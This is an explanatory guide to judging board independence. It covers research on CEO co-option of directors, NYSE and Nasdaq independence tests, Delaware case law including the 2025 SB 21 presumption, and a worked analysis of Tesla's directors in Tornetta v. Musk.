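This is a clever test, but the pay estimate is suspiciously large. It is almost four times the ordinary estimate, and would mean that pay more than doubles as co-option goes from 0 to 1. The test also treats all co-option at the affected companies from 2002 to 2010 as if the rules had caused it, though ordinary retirements must have caused some. And the rules didn't stop chief executives from influencing which independent directors the company added. The test strengthens the case that co-option affects pay, but its estimate of the size of the effect is unreliable.

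### Long service, age and success

Co-option rises with a chief executive's time in office, which explains about half of the variation in co-option in the study. The most obvious objection is therefore that a chief executive may gain power over 15 years for reasons unrelated to who sits on the board. Coles and colleagues had already allowed for years in office in their main results, and they got similar results with residual co-option, the part that time in office does not explain. When they left co-option out and used only years in office, long service had no effect on pay or investment.

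Those answers are fairly convincing for pay but less so for dismissal. Long service by itself weakened the link between performance and dismissal, much as co-option did. When Coles and colleagues used residual co-option and also let other features of the board affect that link, the result was no longer statistically significant.

Their figures also imply that, at companies with average returns, higher co-option went with more forced departures. This is probably because co-option tends to be highest just before a chief executive leaves and drops when a successor starts. Even so, a weaker link between performance and dismissal doesn't necessarily mean fewer dismissals.

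The study's definition of a forced departure is crude. Companies often describe a firing as a resignation, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced and every later one as voluntary. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) describes cases that this rule would misclassify. Julian Day left Sears at 52, by all accounts voluntarily. Ray Irani stepped down as chief executive of Occidental Petroleum at 75, after large investors had pressed for change.

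News reports and company filings help show whether a chief executive was dismissed, but researchers who read them still often disagree. Gentry and colleagues compared their list of dismissals with three that other researchers had used and found that any two lists differed on 10% to 25% of cases. An assessor can check how a particular chief executive left in the *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023*, first released in 2021 and since extended.

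Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimated how many departures were due to performance without classifying each one. They assumed that chief executives who leave when results are excellent would have left anyway, and attributed any higher rate of departure at worse-performing companies to performance. Departures usually classed as voluntary happened at a rate of 6.8% a year among the top performers and 13.7% among the worst, so roughly half of those among the worst performers were probably due to bad results. Overall, they attributed between 38% and 55% of all departures to performance, about twice the share that earlier studies had classed as forced.

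| Chief executive's time in office | Departures classed as forced, per year | Departures due to performance, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Years 7–8 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Year 17 onward | 1.0% | 5.3% |

Long-serving chief executives look almost impossible to fire in the middle column, but much of the decline with years in office comes from treating departures at retirement age as voluntary. Jenter and Lewellen also found high rates of performance-related departure among founders, whom people usually regard as entrenched. If co-option made dismissal two-thirds less sensitive to performance, the right-hand column should probably fall faster as more of the board joins after the chief executive. The comparison is rough because it sorts chief executives by years in office and includes those who chose to leave, but it suggests that the two-thirds figure is too high.

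There is also a selection problem, because successful chief executives are the ones who stay. Their boards may have good reason to forgive a bad year, or may have become friendlier through the kind of bargaining that Hermalin and Weisbach modeled. Coles and colleagues answer this mainly with the 2002 test. Jenter and Lewellen's results support them a little. Boards in that study relied on the last three or four years of performance and largely ignored anything older, so they don't seem to have given chief executives much credit for earlier success.

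### Later studies

Many researchers have since studied how co-option relates to other company decisions, and most have linked it to something shareholders would dislike. *Co-opted boards and bidder performance* found that American companies with more co-opted boards made acquisitions with lower returns. Gull, Rind and Suleman (2025), in *Do Co‐Opted Boards Lead to Managerial Obfuscation?*, found that such companies' annual reports were harder to read. *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) linked co-option to weaker environmental and diversity programs, and independent directors who predated the chief executive to stronger ones. Shareholders disagree about how much they want such programs, so that result is a less clear sign of bad oversight.

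The evidence on takeover defenses is contradictory. Lee, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Substitutes or complements?*, found that American companies with more co-option had fewer defenses. They reasoned that a chief executive with a friendly board needs less protection from other sources. Miah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Co-opted Boards and Anti-Takeover Provisions in US Firms*, found that American companies with more co-option had more defenses between 2012 and 2022, especially if they performed badly or paid their executives unusually well. They reasoned that loyal directors are more willing to approve defenses.

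Both explanations are plausible, but if capture can explain either more defenses or fewer, neither finding is much of a test of whether capture happened. The size of the effect in the newer study is also unclear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025), a summary by three of its authors, says that companies with co-opted boards had 0.8% more defenses, which is tiny, but also that a 1% rise in co-option went with a 1.4% rise in defenses, which would be large.

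Some findings favor co-option. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, mainly through independent directors who joined after the chief executive. A chief executive who is less afraid of dismissal may be more willing to back research that could fail. Yin, Li and Yu (2025), in *Being Friendly Directors*, found that Chinese companies chose the size of their workforce more efficiently after co-option rose. They suggest that chief executives share more information with directors they trust, as in Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards. Even Coles and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that, among companies that depended heavily on skills specific to the business, those with higher co-option were worth more.

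These studies' findings are compatible, because a board can be bad at restraining pay and good at supporting a risky research program. An assessor should therefore give a high score more weight when judging whether the board bargains hard over pay than when judging whether the company is well run.

### What score should prompt a closer look

A score is meaningful only relative to the chief executive's time in office. The table below applies the line from Coles and colleagues' figures to a board of ten. The last column adds one standard deviation of residual co-option (0.22) and rounds up to a whole seat. Perhaps one board in six would reach that number.

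| Years in office | Typical number of later arrivals | Look closer at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 or more |
| 6 | 4 | 7 or more |
| 10 | 5 | 8 or more |
| 15 | 7 | All 10 |

The figures are old but probably still usable. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, directors who joined after the chief executive still hold about half of the seats on American boards. Chief executives' average time in office was 8.1 years in Coles and colleagues' sample, and Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) puts it at 8.5. The line doesn't work for very new chief executives, who start with a score near zero. It is also uninformative for those who have served much longer than 15 years, because almost all the directors who were there before them will have left.

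Even if the score is ordinary, the assessor should find out why earlier directors left in two other cases. The first is when a board has lost all its independent directors from before the chief executive's time within five or six years. The second is when co-option jumps after poor results, when the chief executive should have had little bargaining power.

No co-option score can prove that the chief executive has captured the board, because the score counts every director who joined after the chief executive, whoever chose them. A ten-member board that replaces one of its earlier directors each year reaches 0.60 after six years, even if the chief executive never suggests a candidate. Ferri and colleagues' data on who recommends directors also suggest that many co-opted directors were not the chief executive's idea. Some may be the chief executive's opponents, such as a director whom a dissatisfied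 investor forced onto the board.

A low score doesn't prove independence either. Directors who hired the chief executive may be reluctant to admit that they chose badly, and some may be the chief executive's longtime friends. An executive whom the board is grooming for the top job can also influence appointments before taking office, and directors who join then won't count as co-opted.

The score is more useful alongside the record of how each director was chosen. Suppose an investor proposed two of the six directors in the example who joined after the chief executive, and a director who joined before the chief executive proposed another. If the chief executive had no part in those three choices, that leaves only three of the ten seats for the assessor to concentrate on.

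## Test whether each director is independent

An assessor also has to look at each director's ties, because the date a director joined isn't enough to show whether he or she can judge the chief executive fairly. Stock exchanges use a bright-line test, which sets fixed limits on things like payments and past employment. Judges in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, use a contextual inquiry, in which they consider all of a director's ties to decide whether he or she could judge a particular matter impartially. Since 2025, a director who passes the exchange's test has also started with a large advantage in a Delaware court.

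### The exchanges' limits

Alan Reeve is another invented director at Northfield Pumps. Paul Stritch, the chief executive, gave Reeve his first management job at another company, brought him to Northfield and promoted him three times, eventually to head of operations. Reeve retired four years ago on an ordinary company pension and joined the board last spring. The table compares him with the main limits at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq. A director with any of the ties listed in the table can't count as independent.

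| Disqualifying tie | NYSE | Nasdaq | Reeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked for the company | Within three years | Within three years | Left four years ago |
| Close relative was an executive of the company | Within three years | Within three years | None |
| Received pay from the company, apart from directors' fees and ordinary pensions | Over $120,000 in any 12 months of the last three years | Same | Only his pension |
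| Worked for the company's auditor | Works there now, or worked on the company's audit within three years | Is a partner there now, or worked on the company's audit within three years | Never |
| Was an executive at a firm where one of this company's executives sat on the compensation committee | Now or within three years | Is an executive there now, and the committee service was within three years | Never |
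| Works for a firm that does business with the company | Payments in any of the last three years above $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is more | Payments this year or in any of the last three above $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more | No other job |

Most of these limits also apply to a director's close relatives. Nasdaq counts spouses, parents, children, siblings and anyone who lives in the director's home. The NYSE's list is similar and includes in-laws, but Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements Finalized* notes that it leaves out former relatives after a divorce. Neither list includes cousins or friends.

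The limits on business payments can allow very large ties. Suppose a director is an executive at a supplier with $10 billion in revenue. The company could buy $200 million of goods a year from that supplier under the NYSE's limit, or $500 million under Nasdaq's, and the director could still count as independent. For a director who runs a consulting firm with $3 million in revenue, the limit is $1 million under the NYSE's rule and $200,000 under Nasdaq's. The NYSE would let the firm get a third of its revenue from the company whose managers the director oversees. Nasdaq's limit is lower than the NYSE's for firms with less than $20 million in revenue and higher for larger firms.

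The exchanges also treat charities differently. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* explains that Nasdaq applies its payment limit to nonprofits, so a large enough donation from the company can disqualify a director who runs a charity. The NYSE has no such limit for donations, but the board must consider them.

Both exchanges require the board to make its own judgment, even about a director who passes every bright-line test. NYSE (2026) requires the board to determine that a director has "no material relationship with the listed company". The board of a Nasdaq-listed company must decide whether any relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgment. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) advises boards to record how they decided.

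Reeve could fail this second step, but his fellow directors decide whether he does. They may like him, and a finding against him would bar him from the main committees and might leave the board short of an independent majority, which the exchanges require except at controlled companies. The NYSE's wording also focuses on ties to the company rather than to the chief executive. Reeve owes Stritch his career but no longer has any business with Northfield, so his colleagues could honestly decide that he qualifies as independent.

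### Friends who pass the test

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim tried to measure how many boards look less independent when social ties are considered. They studied the 100 largest American companies from 1996 to 2005, and counted a director as socially tied if he or she had at least two things in common with the chief executive, such as a university, military service or home region.

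By the usual financial and family tests, 87% of the boards were independent. The share fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim also ruled out directors with social ties to the chief executive, so about 29% of the boards that passed the usual tests failed the stricter one. Boards that passed the stricter test paid their chief executives less, and their chief executives' pay and dismissal depended more on company performance.

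This is good evidence that the exchanges' tests miss something, but it doesn't establish that friendship caused the difference. Two people can come from the same state and both have served in the army without having met. Companies whose directors resemble the chief executive may also have other weaknesses, such as a chief executive who has too much say in choosing directors. An assessor shouldn't mark a director down just for having attended the same university as the chief executive, but a shared university is a reason to find out whether the two know each other well.

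### How Delaware judges weigh ties

Judges can consider friendships that a stock exchange's list of disqualifying relationships leaves out. They usually assess a director's independence when a shareholder wants to sue an executive or director on the company's behalf. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. The shareholder can go ahead without the board's consent only by showing that at least half of the directors couldn't decide impartially. A director can't decide impartially if he or she gained personally from the alleged misconduct, would probably be liable for it, or isn't independent of someone who gained or would be liable.

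A judge therefore decides whether a director is independent of a particular person for a particular decision. Reeve might be able to judge a contract with a steel supplier but unable to decide whether Northfield should sue Stritch.

In the best-known case, from 2003, shareholders of the software company Oracle accused its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other insiders of selling shares on inside information. Oracle set up a committee of two new directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. The committee recommended dropping the claims. Neither professor depended on the defendants for money, and both had tenure. But one defendant was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members, another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given it millions and discussed giving much more.

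The judge, Leo Strine, refused to accept the committee's recommendation. He reasoned that people care about more than money, writing that "homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," and that a Stanford professor might find it very uncomfortable to accuse a colleague and two important donors of serious wrongdoing. Strine did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith, and the next year he ruled for the defendants on the merits. Directors who aren't independent can still reach the right answer, but others have less reason to trust it.

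*Beam v. Stewart* (2004) reached the opposite result. A shareholder of Martha Stewart's media company wanted to sue her over the harm caused by her sale of shares in another company, ImClone. The shareholder argued that several directors were too close to Stewart to decide impartially whether the company should sue. One was a longtime friend who had attended a wedding reception with her, and another had reportedly contacted a publisher on her behalf about an unflattering biography. Delaware's Supreme Court found these ties insufficient. It required facts suggesting that a director would rather risk her own reputation than her friendship with Stewart. The court also found it insufficient that Stewart held about 94% of the votes and could have removed any of the directors.

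The two cases came out differently partly because the burden of proof fell on different sides. Oracle's committee had to establish its own independence, while the shareholder in *Beam* had to raise a reasonable doubt about directors whom the court presumed to be independent. Stewart's friends might well have failed if they, like the Stanford professors, had been required to prove their independence.

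*Sandys v. Pincus* (2016) involved the games company Zynga, whose insiders had sold more than $200 million of their shares shortly before the price fell. One director and her husband owned a private plane with Mark Pincus, Zynga's controlling shareholder. The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that people rarely share a plane unless they are very close, since they have to trust each other and cooperate over its use. Two other directors were partners at a venture capital firm that had invested in both Zynga and a company co-founded by Pincus's wife. Zynga's board had not classed them as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the court saw that as a reason to doubt their independence too. One justice dissented.

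The closest case to Reeve's is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and a shareholder wanted to sue executives including Paul Kruse, the chief executive. W.J. Rankin, a director, had started at the company as an assistant to Kruse's father and risen to chief financial officer. The Kruse family had also led a fundraising effort that got a college building named after Rankin. A lower court had considered Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted against Kruse on whether to separate the roles of chief executive and chairman. The Supreme Court disagreed, because that vote was much easier for him than voting to sue a member of the family that had given him his career.

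A tie can matter in these cases even without financial dependence. Reeve no longer needs anything from Stritch, but the Stanford professors didn't need Ellison's money either. Judges have still required a tie stronger than ordinary acquaintance. In a later suit involving Ellison, *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*, the Delaware Court of Chancery again treated casual social relationships and minor business ties as insufficient, but found the directors' ties to him substantial enough for the case to proceed. The same court examined the ties of Tesla's directors in *Tornetta v. Musk*.

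### The 2025 law

In March 2025, Delaware passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which gave the exchanges' tests much more weight in these disputes. The bill became law in 36 days. *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions involving interested directors* (Barton, 2025) reports that the governor had asked for it after several companies moved their legal home to another state or threatened to.

The new rule is in Section 144(d)(2) of the Delaware Code, and works like this:

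1. The company has shares listed on a national exchange.
2. Its board determines that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria.
3. The director is not personally a party to the transaction in dispute.
4. A court must then presume that the director is disinterested, meaning that the director has no material interest in the transaction and no material relationship with anyone who does.
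5. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing such an interest or relationship.

A relationship is material for a director if it "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment". It can be familial, financial, professional or of any other kind, so a judge may still consider a close friendship. But the shareholder now has to produce stronger facts about the friendship.

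The presumption has an odd gap for chief executives. If a transaction involves a controlling shareholder, the board has to apply the exchange's criteria to the director's ties with that shareholder, as though the shareholder were the company. The board doesn't have to do the same for a chief executive who isn't a controlling shareholder. So if Northfield bought a warehouse from Stritch, a court would presume that Reeve was disinterested because he had no recent ties to Northfield, even though the concern would be his ties to Stritch.

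SB 21 also provides, in Section 144(d)(3), that if a person with a material interest in a transaction nominated a director or voted to elect them, this "shall not, of itself, be evidence" that the director is not disinterested. Delaware courts had already taken much the same view. A judge can still consider the nomination along with other facts. Evidence that the chief executive picked a director is useful to an assessor even when it would not be enough to win a lawsuit.

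Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, a challenge by shareholders to the law's safe harbors. These procedures protect directors, executives and controlling shareholders from damages and court orders over a conflicted transaction. One of the usual ways to qualify is approval by disinterested directors. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026), one of the two constitutional questions was whether the law took away the Court of Chancery's power to hear cases about directors' duties. The justices held that it did not, because the lower court still hears the claims and decides whether the directors met the safe harbor conditions.

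According to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*, the justices also allowed the law to apply to transactions that happened before it passed, except in disputes already under way by February 17, 2025. They were deciding whether the legislature had the power to pass the law, so their ruling is not evidence that the presumption identifies independent directors accurately.

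### The first rulings on the presumption

The first decision to interpret the presumption came on June 15, 2026. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurance company, had given its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million in shares. A shareholder wanted to sue over the grant and had to show that at least six of the eleven directors couldn't consider the claim impartially. He conceded that five were independent of Foley, so he had to prove his case for all six of the others. In *Ayers v. Foley*, the judge, Lori Will (2026), found that he had failed to do so for three of them, which was enough to dismiss that part of the case.

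The three directors had quite a few ties to Foley:

- All three sat with him on the boards of other companies connected to him, and two had collected fees from those boards over ten years.
- All three held small non-voting stakes in the owner of the Vegas Golden Knights, a hockey team in which Foley had also invested.
- Two had minority stakes alongside him in a business that invested in European soccer teams.
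- One was a managing director at a private equity firm that had done deals with companies connected to Foley.
- Another was a limited partner in an entity whose general partner Foley chaired.

Will found the ties insufficient because the shareholder hadn't shown why any of them mattered much to the directors. The shareholder hadn't explained how large the board fees were compared with the directors' wealth, what the terms of the sports investments were, or whether Foley could take anything valuable away from them. The shareholder argued, evidently with Zynga in mind, that co-owning a sports team was more exclusive than sharing a plane, but Will saw no legal difference between a stake in a team and any other private investment. She also rejected the idea that many weak ties add up to a strong one, writing that "volume alone cannot substitute for materiality".

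The shareholder might well have lost under the old law too. Will relied on decisions from before 2025 for many of these points, and found that the claim about sports teams failed even the older standard. *Ayers* may therefore matter most for Will's holding that the presumption applies to deciding whether a shareholder can sue without the board's consent, as well as to the safe harbors.

The presumption didn't help the directors with a separate claim about their own pay, because they were parties to the pay decision. Will let part of that claim proceed.

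A second ruling, in August, concerned a career much like Reeve's. Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, had agreed to sell itself to a business controlled by the father of its former chief executive. Whole Earth's executive chairman, Irwin Simon, stood to receive $1.4 million from a consulting agreement. In 2001 Simon had hired one of the directors, Ira Lamel, as finance chief of another company, where Lamel earned at least $12 million before leaving in 2014. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, Will (2026) called these facts "particularized, but insubstantial" because the working relationship had ended about a decade before the merger.

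Reeve's ties are stronger than Lamel's, because Reeve left only four years ago and Stritch had promoted him repeatedly at two companies. They are weaker than Rankin's in one way, since Stritch hasn't persuaded anyone to name a building after Reeve. Blue Bell was also a private company, so the new presumption wouldn't have protected Rankin. If a shareholder sued Stritch today, a court could plausibly rule either way on Reeve's independence.

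A board can have enough disinterested directors and still handle a conflict badly. Whole Earth's directors lost the protection of the safe harbor at that stage because Will found it reasonably conceivable that they had been grossly negligent. The former chief executive had leaked confidential information to his father's firm and refused to promise to stop, yet the board let him see confidential material again.

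### Predictability and its price

The best argument for the 2025 law is that directors need to know the rules before they act. Suppose Stritch offers to sell Northfield some land, and the board wants a committee of disinterested directors to consider it. Under the older approach, a judge might decide two years later that an old friendship had disqualified one of them. Companies could then face an expensive lawsuit over a fair deal. Horvath, Siegel and Wang, in *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*, welcome *Ayers* because it should discourage challenges based on trivial ties. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, in *New Day, New Rules*, also expect less litigation. All six work at large corporate law firms whose clients benefit from fewer shareholder lawsuits, but they are right that the older cases made outcomes hard to predict.

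The Council of Institutional Investors opposed the presumption before the bill passed. In a letter that Barton quotes, it pointed out that exchange independence standards are "generally based on voluntary disclosure in director questionnaires", so a board may never learn about a conflict that a director leaves out. The council also worried that overriding court decisions by statute would make Delaware law less predictable and estimated that the bill could affect as many as 34 rulings from the past 40 years.

 

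SB 21 also changed which records shareholders can see before they sue. As Micheletti and colleagues explain, the directors' questionnaires are now on the list of documents that a qualifying shareholder can inspect, which should make false or incomplete answers easier to find. But a shareholder who wants emails and other messages must show a "compelling need" by clear and convincing evidence. Close friendships are more likely to show up in messages than in a questionnaire, so some of the best evidence of personal ties is now harder to get, even though shareholders need stronger facts to prove them.

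### Judging a director outside court

An assessor doesn't have to adopt a court's presumption. Both 2026 rulings came before trial, when Will was deciding whether the shareholders had alleged enough to continue. A ruling that a shareholder did not allege enough is weak evidence that the directors were independent.

The facts missing from *Ayers* are still a good guide to what to look for. For each tie between a director and the chief executive, an assessor can ask:

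- How much is it worth to the director, compared with the director's other income and wealth?
- Could the chief executive end it, or offer more of the same?
- How recently was it active, and how long did it last?
- Do the two share anything that mere colleagues usually wouldn't, such as family holidays or a plane?

An assessor should use the answers to judge a director's independence separately for each kind of decision. Reeve probably knows Northfield's factories better than any other director, and nothing suggests that he would be biased in choosing an auditor or approving a new plant. On Stritch's pay or dismissal, the assessor should treat Reeve as not independent unless there is good evidence that he has opposed Stritch on something that mattered to Stritch.

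## A worked example: the Tesla directors in Tornetta v. Musk

In *Tornetta v. Musk*, a lawsuit over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, Kathaleen McCormick (2024), the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, judged whether six directors were independent of Musk for one decision. She drew on 1,704 exhibits and the directors' testimony. A higher court later restored Musk's pay, but her opinion is still a good model of how to weigh a director's ties and conduct together.

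### The pay plan and the question of control

In January 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk options to buy shares at the market price, then about $350. The options came in 12 installments, each covering 1% of the company's shares. Musk would earn an installment only if Tesla's market value passed the next threshold and the company met a target for revenue or adjusted earnings. Tesla was then worth a little over $50 billion, and the thresholds rose from $100 billion to $650 billion in steps of $50 billion.

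The options could have been worth as much as $55.8 billion. Tesla's adviser valued them at about $2.6 billion, allowing for the chance that Musk would miss some targets. That value was 33 times that of his previous plan, from 2012.

Musk already owned 21.9% of Tesla, so ignoring dilution, each $50 billion step in the company's market value would add about $11 billion to the value of his existing shares, and all the steps together would add about $131 billion.

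Delaware judges normally defer to a board on pay. Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, argued that Musk controlled Tesla, in which case the defendants would have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Musk didn't have enough shares to win a vote alone, but McCormick calculated that he needed only about a third of the other shares, while his opponents needed about 71% of them. He was also chief executive and chairman, and directors thought him irreplaceable. He sometimes ignored the board, for example by suspending Bitcoin payments it had approved. McCormick decided only whether Musk controlled the decision on his pay, not whether he controlled Tesla in general.

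### The six directors who voted

Tesla had nine directors. Six voted, because Musk and his brother Kimbal stayed out of the vote and Steve Jurvetson was on leave. Four of the six, Antonio Gracias, Ira Ehrenpreis, Robyn Denholm and Brad Buss, made up the compensation committee. The other two were James Murdoch and Linda Johnson Rice.

Gracias, a private-equity investor whom Tesla had called its lead independent director, had the closest ties to Musk. He held interests worth more than $1 billion in companies Musk controlled, and he and his fund had made many of their investments at Musk's personal invitation. He had once lent Musk $1 million and couldn't remember whether he charged interest. Their families had spent Christmas together. McCormick found that either the business ties or the friendship would have been enough on its own to compromise his independence.

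Ehrenpreis, a venture capitalist, had chaired both the compensation and nominating committees since 2009. He held at least $75 million in Musk's other companies, had invested in Kimbal Musk's restaurants, and found that his Tesla seat helped him raise money for his funds. He agreed that his relationship with the Musk brothers had significantly influenced his career. McCormick accepted that it was debatable whether these ties made him beholden to Musk in general, but thought his conduct showed he was beholden on the pay plan. She gave no weight to his tweet professing his love for Musk, because it was a joke.

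McCormick found that Murdoch, a media executive, was compromised by his friendship with Musk. Their families had vacationed together in Israel, Mexico and the Bahamas, and on one of those trips Musk asked Kimbal to help him decide whether to add Murdoch to the board. Money wasn't the problem, since Tesla paid Murdoch only about $35,000 in cash for 2017 and 2018, and he and his company invested about $70 million in SpaceX only after the vote.

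Denholm and Buss had no personal relationship with Musk. Denholm's pay as a Tesla director from 2014 to 2017 was worth about $17 million when Tesla issued it, and she later made $280 million by selling some of her options, which she called "life-changing." About 44% of Buss's wealth came from Tesla and SolarCity, a solar company that Musk chaired and where Buss had been finance chief. Tornetta didn't claim that Musk had set their pay to buy their loyalty. McCormick therefore treated the money as one factor in assessing how they behaved.

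Tornetta conceded that Johnson Rice, who ran a family publishing business, had no compromising ties to Musk. Gracias, a friend, had recommended her for the board. She voted for the plan like everyone else, so the vote can't be used to distinguish the independent directors from the others.

Judging these directors by when they joined would have misled an assessor. Gracias and Ehrenpreis joined the board in 2007, a year before Musk became chief executive, so a co-option score would treat them as holdovers and Johnson Rice as co-opted, although Musk had been chairman since 2004. McCormick didn't count long service as a tie in itself, but the two men's investments and friendships with Musk had had many years to grow.

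### How the board behaved

Musk largely set the timetable. A schedule from June 2017 gave the compensation committee less than three weeks to finish. Its pay consultant asked for more time, and Ehrenpreis refused. The process slowed in July, and McCormick inferred that Musk was responsible. Musk asked for another pause while Tesla struggled to build its Model 3, then restarted the process in November. He changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten meetings at which directors discussed the plan.

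He also made every proposal that mattered on size:

| Date | Proposal | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Musk asks for 15% of existing shares | 25.2 million |
| November 9, 2017 | Musk asks for ten more percentage points of ownership, after dilution | 29.0 million |
| December 1, 2017 | Musk asks for 10% of existing and potential shares | 20.9 million |
| January 2018 | The board approves 12% of existing shares | 20.3 million |

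Musk had meant the November request as a cut. When Tesla's lawyers found that it was an increase, he lowered it himself. At trial, he described this as "me negotiating against myself."

The defendants said the board had won a concession by using 12 installments instead of the 10 that Musk's later proposals implied, because Tesla would have to grow by another $100 billion before he got the full award. McCormick agreed that this was better for shareholders. But according to notes from the time, the directors chose 12 because they preferred to count existing shares, which was simpler, and 12% of those came to roughly what Musk had asked for.

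Ehrenpreis testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things." Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel and Musk's former divorce lawyer, was one of the main go-betweens. The questions that directors didn't ask are better evidence of weak bargaining than their friendly tone, since a board can be polite and still bargain. A consultant's presentation in August 2017 included the question of whether Musk needed any more pay, given the shares he owned, and McCormick found no sign that any director discussed it. The agenda for a call with Musk in September included whether he should commit to spending time on Tesla, but nobody raised it. The committee never had a standard comparison with other companies' pay plans, which would have shown how far outside the normal range this one was.

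Tesla then told shareholders that every member of the compensation committee was independent. Its proxy statement left out the members' personal ties to Musk and the April 2017 call in which he had proposed the plan's basic terms to Ehrenpreis, although at least four earlier drafts had described the call. McCormick concluded that the shareholders who approved the plan had not been fully informed, so the defendants still had to prove that it was fair. They failed, and she canceled the whole award.

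### The case for the defense

The defendants described the deal as "6% for $600 billion of growth in stockholder value." Musk would get nothing from the plan unless Tesla's value roughly doubled. In the adviser's simulations, Tesla reached the first threshold about 46% of the time and each threshold from the sixth onward less than 10% of the time. Tesla had met every target by January 2023, and its shareholders had become much richer.

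McCormick doubted that all the targets were hard to meet, because Tesla disclosed soon after the vote that it would probably meet three of the revenue and earnings targets within about a year. This is a fair criticism of the early operating targets, but it does little to show that the market-value thresholds were easy. Her argument that Tesla didn't need the plan is more convincing. Musk testified that he would have stayed without it, and his existing shares already gave him a huge incentive to grow the company. The defendants couldn't prove that the plan had caused the growth. She later stressed, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Awarding Attorney's Fees and Denying Motion to Revise the Post-Trial Opinion* (2024), that she had never said the board should have paid Musk nothing.

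Shareholders approved the plan in March 2018 with 73% of the votes cast, excluding the Musk brothers' shares. They approved it again in June 2024, after McCormick's ruling, with a majority of the disinterested shares represented at the meeting. This time Tesla had sent them her entire opinion, so they could read about the directors' ties.

The second vote is good evidence that shareholders were happy with the results. It is weaker evidence that the 2018 price was fair, because by then Musk had met the targets, and Tesla had warned that a replacement plan might bring an accounting charge of more than $25 billion. It can't show that the directors were independent in 2018. Independence was again a weakness in the board's preparations for the second vote. The board put two directors on a special committee, but Joe Gebbia stepped down over possible doubts about his independence, and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson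 finished the work alone.

In December 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to change the result. It held that the defendants couldn't create new evidence after losing a trial, that they had raised the defense too late, that a shareholder vote alone couldn't cure a conflicted deal with a controller, and that the new proxy statement was misleading too.

### The appeal, Texas and a larger award

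On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation and restored the 2018 award (*In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*). Canceling a contract is supposed to put both sides back where they started. The justices held that this was impossible after Musk had done six years of work, and that the rise in the value of his existing shares couldn't count as payment for it. They also held that Tornetta, not the defendants, had to propose a workable alternative. He hadn't, so he received $1 in nominal damages. His lawyers' fee fell from $345 million to four times their normal charges, a sum the defendants had put at $54.5 million.

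The justices did not rule on whether any director was independent. They wrote that they had "varying views on the liability determination" and resolved the case on narrower grounds. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes that they also avoided deciding whether the plan was fair or whether the second vote had ratified it. The Delaware Supreme Court therefore neither cleared Tesla's directors nor endorsed McCormick's findings about them. An assessor can still rely on much of the evidence she collected, since most of it came from company documents and the directors' testimony.

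Tesla had left Delaware by then. Hours after the January 2024 ruling, Musk announced a shareholder vote on moving Tesla's legal home to Texas, and shareholders approved it that June. Sherman and Neely (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk's 2018 Equity Award*, point out that the appeal left open several questions that had encouraged other companies to leave too.

On November 6, 2025, while the appeal was pending, shareholders approved another award, which could give Musk up to 12% of Tesla's voting shares over ten years. Meridian's *Tesla's Mega Grant to Musk* (2025) reports that the award won more than 75% of the shares cast, even though both major proxy advisers, which advise investors on how to vote, recommended against it. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 73% from 2018, which excluded the Musk brothers' shares.

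The board had evidently improved its procedure. Tesla (2025) told shareholders that a special committee had spent seven months on the new plan. But in the same letter it said the basic question was whether they wanted to keep Musk as chief executive, which makes it hard to tell whether shareholders approved of the price or feared losing him. Glass Lewis (2025), a proxy adviser, also recommended voting against Ehrenpreis, who was seeking re-election after 18 years on the board. At the same meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*, shareholders overruled the board by backing annual elections for all directors.

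### Which findings would survive under the 2025 law

The answers in the table assume that the same facts arose today at a Delaware company and that a judge had to decide before trial whether a shareholder could sue. They are inferences, because no court has applied the 2025 law to these directors.

| Finding in 2024 | Likely result before trial | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Musk controlled the decision | Fails | The law now requires a controller without a majority to hold at least a third of the votes |
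| Kimbal Musk wasn't independent | Survives | An executive's brother fails the exchange's test, so no presumption protects him |
| Gracias wasn't independent | Survives | His investments were huge, and Musk could stop inviting him into new ones |
| Ehrenpreis wasn't independent | Could go either way | His investments were large, but the finding relied partly on his conduct |
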